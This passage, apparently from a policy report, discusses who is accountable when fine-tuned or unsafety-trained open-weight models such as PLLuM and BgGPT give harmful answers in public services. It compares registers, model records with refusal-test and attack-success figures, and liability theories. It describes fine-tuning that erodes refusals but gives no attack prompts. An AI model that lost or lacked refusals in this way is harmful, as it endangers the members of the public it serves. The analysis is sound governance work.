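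Canada's assessment is a questionnaire about a system's risks and precautions, and the answers determine an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review. Departments must publish the results before using the system and update them when its functions or scope change. Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues listed 303 federal uses of automated tools in 2024, when the government had published about twenty assessments. Many of the 303 fell outside the rules, so the gap shows how much a register can omit when it covers only systems that help make decisions, not how often departments broke the rules. Such a register would probably omit the benefits assistant too.

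Of these forms, only the British one clearly covers a public chatbot that answers general questions. It would be far more useful here if it also had fields for the exact parent model and the results of the same refusal test on both the parent and the installed version.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for ordinary software, can also describe AI models. For the benefits assistant, the list would contain Meta's chat model, the contractor's LoRA supplement, the output filter and the system prompt, each with a supplier, a version and a checksum. If researchers discovered a fault in one version of Llama, a government that kept such lists could search them for every service using that version. Without the lists, officials would have to ask each contractor.

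The search works only if someone has entered the parent model. The early 2025 PLLuM card has a table of parents in its text, but its machine-readable header contains only the licence and the language. The automatically generated family tree on BgGPT's page lists four compressed copies of the model but no parent. INSAIT merged its own weights with Google's base and chat versions to make BgGPT, so a complete entry would list at least these three components and the share of each.

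Automatic entries can also be wrong. In June 2026, the download site listed the newest 12B chat model from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs as having 415,000 parameters instead of about 12 billion.

Names are also unreliable because publishers change them. *PLLuM-12B-chat*, from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is an early file list for a model that the ministry's account, CYFRAGOVPL, later renamed PLLuM-12B-chat-2412. The ministry notes the change on the new page, which is good practice. The early list shows seven rounds of edits. The latest changed only the description, while the weights dated from the month before. A new revision number therefore doesn't necessarily mean a new model, so a record should give the checksum of the weight files.

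A model can still behave differently when its checksum is the same. INSAIT's model card explains how to load BgGPT with its numbers rounded to eight bits, which halves the memory it needs without creating a new file. An agency could test the full-precision model but run the rounded one in its service, and both would have the same checksum. The record therefore has to include the settings used in the test and in the service.

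### A one-page record for a PLLuM model

The record below covers the first-generation 8B chat version. The figures come from Kocoń and colleagues and the ministry's download pages. "Unknown" means that neither source has the answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-PLLuM-8B-chat, later renamed Llama-PLLuM-8B-chat-2412 |
| Publisher | Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Checksum of the tested files | **Unknown** |
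| Parent | Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training |
| Change 1 | Continued pre-training on about 30 billion openly licensed tokens |
| Change 2 | Short final pre-training on about 500 million tokens of selected text |
| Change 3 | Instruction tuning on 57,940 examples; result released as the instruct version |
| Change 4 | Preference training on Polish data; number of pairs used for this model **unknown** |
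| Who made the changes | Consortium led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology; institution that ran each stage **unknown** |
| Refusal test | 18,656 harmful and 9,724 harmless prompts in Polish |
| Parent's results | **Unknown** |
| After change 3 | Attack success 78.60%; false refusal 1.20% |
| After change 4 | Attack success 0.76%; false refusal 5.27% |
| Judges | Llama Guard for harmful answers; an unnamed model of the consortium's own for refusals |
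| Repeated runs and randomness settings | **Unknown** |
| Results by topic | **Unknown**, though the prompts cover 14 kinds of hazard |
| Results in English | **Unknown** |
| Filter | Guard is available; each operator decides whether to use it |
| Services that use this version | **Unknown** |
| Contact for faults | General project address only |
| Who can repair it | The project can release a new version; each operator must install it |

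Meta's chat model is absent because it isn't the parent.

A town hall that fine-tunes this model should add a row for its own change and repeat the refusal test, without altering the earlier rows. If attack success rose from 0.76 to 15 per cent in the new row, the town hall and its contractor would have to explain the rise, and the consortium could cite its own result. If the town hall enters "not tested", readers learn that the 0.76 per cent no longer describes the model in use.

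The empty field for services is the hardest to fill, because anyone may download the weights without telling the ministry. The project does know who has the weights of one later model. CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM 12b nc chat 2507* requires applicants to give their name, email address and institution, and NASK can refuse them. These checks exist because Polish copyright law lets only universities, research institutes and similar bodies use the texts behind the model. NASK could also use the applicants' details to warn every user about a dangerous fault, if its privacy notice allowed it. Developers of ordinary open-weight models could offer a voluntary mailing list for the same purpose.

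The contact field should be easy to fill. The project's general address changed when NASK took over from Wrocław, and neither address was specifically for reporting harmful answers. The discussion tab for *PLLuM-12B-instruct-2412*, from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, offers another channel, but it contained no reports. Users may have found no faults, or they may not have thought to report them there.

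### Misleading scores and useful secrets

Recording the loss of a safeguard doesn't restore it, so published figures help only if someone with the authority to reject a model reads them before choosing one.

Even a careful reader can misunderstand the figures, because the consortium uses the name "False Rejection Rate" for two different measures. In one test, it is the share of answers that were at least as good as a reference answer, so PLLuM-12B-nc-chat's 1.000 is the best possible score and doesn't mean that the model refuses everything. In the main safety test, it is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, which is 3.31 per cent. A record should therefore define each score in a sentence, state whether high or low is better and name the judge. People checked some of the automatic judgements in the first test and agreed with 98.4 per cent of those on harmful answers. The consortium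 reports no such check of Llama Guard's verdicts in the main test.

Voluntary records also put developers who disclose test results at a disadvantage. PLLuM's published figure of 78.60 per cent looks alarming beside BgGPT's missing one, although BgGPT might do better or worse on the same prompts. A compulsory field that accepts "not tested" as an answer would make the gap visible, and buyers could then treat it as a reason for doubt.

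Agencies that worry about attracting attackers gain little by hiding weaknesses in the weights, because anyone can download a PLLuM model and measure its refusals in an afternoon. Secrecy helps more with a running service, whose filter and system prompt an attacker can't inspect. An agency can publish the model's name, the test dates and the failure rates, and show the successful attack prompts and the filter's thresholds only to an auditor and the organisations that can fix the weaknesses. Withholding some test questions also keeps later models from being trained on them. The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs account publishes no datasets, which protects the questions but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. If a test exposes a serious fault in a service in use, the agency should repair it before publishing the details. It should also set a deadline for the repair, such as 30 days,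 because otherwise a security exception could keep an embarrassing result hidden for years.

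## Proposals for dividing responsibility

A court or parliament needs a rule for deciding who is responsible for a model's dangerous reply, even with a complete record of who changed the model and how. Responsibility could go to whoever controls the faulty part, whoever intentionally made the relevant choice, or whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Alternatively, each organisation could have its own duties, or a common fund could pay for the harm.

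These rules are easiest to compare on the same harm. Suppose the woman who asks about her tablets gets the same dangerous answer in each of these situations:

- **Erosion:** a contractor fine-tunes a chat model on the ministry's letters and weakens its refusals by accident.
- **Omission:** a research institute starts from a base model, teaches it to follow instructions and publishes it without safety training. A town hall puts it on its website.
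- **Language gap:** a developer publishes a chat model that refuses reliably in English but never did in the agency's language. The agency installs it unchanged.

PLLuM's instruct versions come close to the omission, and the Polish results of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come close to the language gap.

### Control over the faulty layer

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers in which different organisations hold rights. It proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", in which a register records who holds each layer. Whoever controls a layer could then be liable when it fails. Owning the finished system would not by itself make an organisation responsible for layers it cannot control. The idea comes from the economists Grossman and Hart, who defined ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that a contract leaves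 open.

The argument for this rule is that liability changes behaviour only if the liable party can change something. If a ministry has bought a finished assistant and has no right to retrain it, making the ministry pay does not repair the model.

Under this rule, the contractor would be accountable in the erosion case because it chose the training data and ran the training. Leyi Zhang reaches a similar conclusion in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, arguing that the law treats fine-tuning by third parties as ordinary use of a model, although it changes the model's behaviour and risks, so legal responsibility no longer matches actual control. In the omission case, the institute controlled whether the model had safety training, and the town hall controlled whether the public was offered that version.

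Responsibility for the language gap is harder to assign because several parties can change the same weights. The developer controlled the refusals until release, but afterwards the agency could retrain the model too. The developer could argue that the agency is now responsible for the refusals. The agency could reply that permission to retrain the model gives it little control if it has no engineers or training data.

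A court could assign responsibility by asking who controlled the weights when the fault arose. Under that test, the developer would be responsible for the language gap and the contractor for the erosion of safeguards. The test would not divide responsibility for a fault that both helped to cause, such as when a contractor's careless training weakens refusals that were already fragile when the developer released the model.

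Control without knowledge is also a weak basis for blame. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that a party must have both at the same time to be responsible. Reed and colleagues would therefore consider each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. They would still hold the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the AI acts. They wrote about regulated activities such as banking, but the same reasoning would keep the agency answerable in all three situations. This approach is probably fairer than looking at control alone, but its results are harder to predict, since nobody has said how much each factor should count.

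### Intention at each step

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) notes that people choose a machine-learning system's goal before training, then make further choices about training, deployment, the user's request and supervision of the running system. For each party, Hilbert asks whether the choice was its own, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of responsibility should be. Hilbert assigns more responsibility to parties with more specific intentions about the output.

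Hilbert explains this with dice. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land up, but the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds, so its responsibility for a particular roll depends on what it could foresee. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer and the contractor both influenced how likely the model was to produce the sentence that hurt the woman, although nobody chose that sentence.

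If a later party removes safeguards, Hilbert would reduce the developer's share of responsibility and increase the later party's. This works well for deliberate removal and also for the institute's omission, because the institute knew it was publishing a version without the safety stage. The developer's share would be small if it had clearly labelled its base model and also offered a chat model. Hilbert also allows adequate warnings to shift responsibility for open models towards those who deploy and use them, so a prominent notice from the institute would increase the town hall's share.

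Intention is much less useful for assigning responsibility for the erosion of safeguards, because the contractor only meant to teach the assistant about housing benefit. Hilbert extends the scale down to negligence to cover such accidents, so that a party is responsible for what it should have known. Holding a specialist contractor responsible is sensible, since it should have known about the risk. But this result depends on foreseeability, and a court could reach it through ordinary negligence law without any theory of intention. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence, with qualifications, as a basis for claims over the development and release of such models, partly because it is flexible.

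The scheme also leaves the contractor's position unclear. Hilbert assigns training to "the AI developer" and deployment to the company that offers the service. A second company that trains the same model appears only in a list of unsolved problems.

Responsibility for the language gap depends largely on what the developer told its users. If it advertised the model for Polish, it intended Polish speakers to rely on it, but the agency made the riskier choice if the developer warned that it had not tested refusals in Polish. The developer should not escape responsibility merely because it charged nothing. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from claims for harm they caused.

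### The cheapest prevention

Economists approach the question by adding up costs. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) defines the goal as minimising the sum of precaution costs and expected accident losses. In one example, an accident costs 100 and has a 15 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes care, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, although high care prevents more accidents. By the same reasoning, the law should not demand that a model's harmful answers be eliminated at any cost.

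Lawyers often simplify this into a rule that makes the *least-cost avoider* liable, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) credits the idea to work by Calabresi and Hirschoff and by Demsetz in 1972, and lists American court decisions that use it. A claimant would identify the precautions that could have stopped the harm, estimate the cost of each, and argue that the party with the cheapest one should pay. That party then has a reason to act next time, and the others do not waste money duplicating its work.

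In the erosion case, the contractor is the obvious candidate for responsibility, because it can add safety examples and run a before-and-after test at little cost. In the omission case, the easiest precaution is for the institute to add a one-sentence notice to the download page, but that prevents harm only if the town hall reads it and picks another version. If many town halls are likely to miss the notice, safety training by the institute may cost less overall, because it has to be done only once.

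Who should fix the language gap depends on how many agencies use the model. Suppose that good safety training in Polish would cost the developer €200,000, while an agency could repair its own copy for €15,000. If only one agency uses the model, the local repair is far cheaper. If 40 agencies use it, their separate repairs cost €600,000, so the developer should do the work. The developer's training becomes the cheaper option at 14 agencies. But the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many agencies use it in Polish, and a court hearing one woman's claim sees only one of them. A national institute could also repair the model once for everyone, which might be cheapest, but it would be odd to hold an institute liable for not volunteering.

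Looking for a single cheapest party can also leave useful precautions untaken. Shavell gives another example, in which drivers can take care at a cost of 3 and cyclists at a cost of 2:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Cyclists only | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Drivers only | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Drivers who take care alone reduce the total cost of accidents more than cyclists who take care alone, but the cost is lowest when both take care. The same is probably true of developers and contractors. A developer that publishes safety examples makes the contractor's job cheaper, but the contractor still has to use them and test the result. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's work to AI supply chains and likewise conclude that if several parties can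 reduce a harm, any party the rule does not hold liable is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

The rule also requires the parties to know a lot about each other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court will blame. Each party's precautions also reduce the other's risk of liability, so both are tempted to wait. A ministry might leave out an output filter, hoping the model will refuse harmful requests, while the contractor skips the refusal test, hoping the ministry will add a filter.

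Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines can work better, because a party that breaks a fixed rule pays even if no accident follows, and so cannot rely on the other's care. They assume that the regulator is free from problems such as capture by industry, and that the parties cannot agree beforehand on who takes care. A ministry and its contractor can agree on this in their contract. The contractor usually has only a standard licence from the developer, so the problem is likely to be worse between the contractor and the developer.

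### Duties at each stage

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, jointly propose dividing responsibility among developers, modifiers, hosting services and deployers (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Each would have its own internal rules and checks, because releasing a model's weights does not transfer the developer's controls.

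Before release, the developer would examine both its model and the versions that others could make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected model helps only those who install it, whereas a company that runs its own model can update it for everyone.

Under this approach, one party's failure does not excuse another's. If fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals, the developer may have neglected to test how well they survive harmless training, the contractor may not have compared the original and fine-tuned models, and the ministry may not have asked for the results. A regulator could act on all three failures without waiting for a court to decide which was the "real" cause.

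When the institute omits safety training, this approach also involves the hosting site, which the other proposals mostly ignore. The institute would have to document the omission, and the site could require every publisher to state whether a model has had safety training. Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites as the main place for oversight after release, although they note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

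The language gap would fall mainly under the developer's duty to evaluate its model before release. Tse and colleagues list adaptation to less widely supported languages as a benefit of open weights, but do not specifically ask developers to test refusals in those languages.

These duties are voluntary, and the framework would barely apply to a typical public service. It covers models near the frontier of what AI can do and recommends lighter measures for weaker ones, so an assistant built on a model with 8 billion parameters would probably be outside its scope. It also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

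A government could make such duties compulsory, as the EU has done for some roles, but it would also need someone to enforce them. Hilbert notes that public institutes for testing AI, such as those in the United States and Britain, cannot order a recall. A duty that covered only known faults would, like GSA's reporting rule, reward contractors for not looking for faults. Reed and colleagues find the same incentive in existing regulation. A duty to run a refusal test and keep the result would avoid this.

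### A common fund

Hilbert suggests pooled compensation when several companies contributed to a harm and nobody can prove how much each contributed. One example is the US vaccine injury fund, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60 per cent of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Another example is the shared insurance fund that nuclear operators must pay into.

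The woman with the tablets would benefit in all three situations. She would have to show that she was injured and what the assistant told her, but not who was responsible for its failure to refuse. She could recover her losses even if the contractor was bankrupt.

The three situations are clearer than many real cases would be, because good tests and records can reveal the cause of each. A fund would be more useful if the faults overlapped, for example if a model was already unreliable at refusing harmful requests in Polish and the contractor's training then made it less reliable.

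The fund gives contributors less reason to be careful. In Shavell's first example, moderate care costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 5. A contractor that pays for its own accidents will take that care. If 200 contractors share every loss equally, the same care saves each of them only 0.025, so a contractor that considers only its own costs will not spend 3. The fund could charge more to contractors that fail refusal tests, or reclaim its payments from those that never ran them. Either measure would require some of the investigation that the fund was meant to avoid. Hilbert proposes such funds to complement fault-based claims, not replace them.

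Open weights also make it hard to decide who should contribute. A government can tax the price of a vaccine dose, but a free download has no price to tax. A 1 per cent levy on 200 public contracts, each worth €100,000 a year, would raise €200,000 a year, but contractors would pay it, as would agencies through higher prices. A developer that gave its model away would pay nothing, even if the harm occurred because the model was poor at refusing harmful requests in Polish. To include developers, the levy would need another basis, such as their revenue from paid AI services.

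### Where the answers diverge

| Rule | Erosion | Omission | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Contractor | Institute for the training; town hall for choosing that version | Developer, if control at release counts; otherwise arguably the agency |
| Intention | Contractor, for what it should have known | Institute; more for the town hall after a clear warning | Developer if it advertised the language; agency if it ignored a warning |
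| Cheapest prevention | Contractor, ideally with the developer's help | Institute | Developer if many agencies use the language; otherwise the agency |
| Duties at each stage | Developer, contractor and ministry | Institute, hosting site and town hall | Developer and agency |
| Common fund | All contributors | All contributors | All contributors |

Every rule except the common fund holds the contractor responsible for the weakened safeguards. The rules differ more on the developer's share of responsibility. The contractor would have little excuse for not testing if the developer had published evidence that harmless training weakened its model's refusals. If the developer had found this out but not disclosed it, its share should rise under any rule that considers what each party knew.

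In the case of the missing training, the main disagreement is over warnings. Hilbert's approach gives them considerable weight, because a town hall that reads a warning and goes ahead has made its own choice. An economist would ask how many town halls read the warning and can act on it. A warning that works for engineers may not help an official who knows only that the ministry published the model. A rule based on control might hold the institute responsible for the missing training whatever the warning said.

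The proposals disagree most about the language gap, because no one damaged the model after its release. A rule that counts the legal freedom to retrain a model as control would be harsh on an agency with no engineers. But that agency could still have tested the model in its own language before opening the service. The developer could also have run such a test before advertising the model where that language is spoken, and the results would have been useful to every agency that works in that language.
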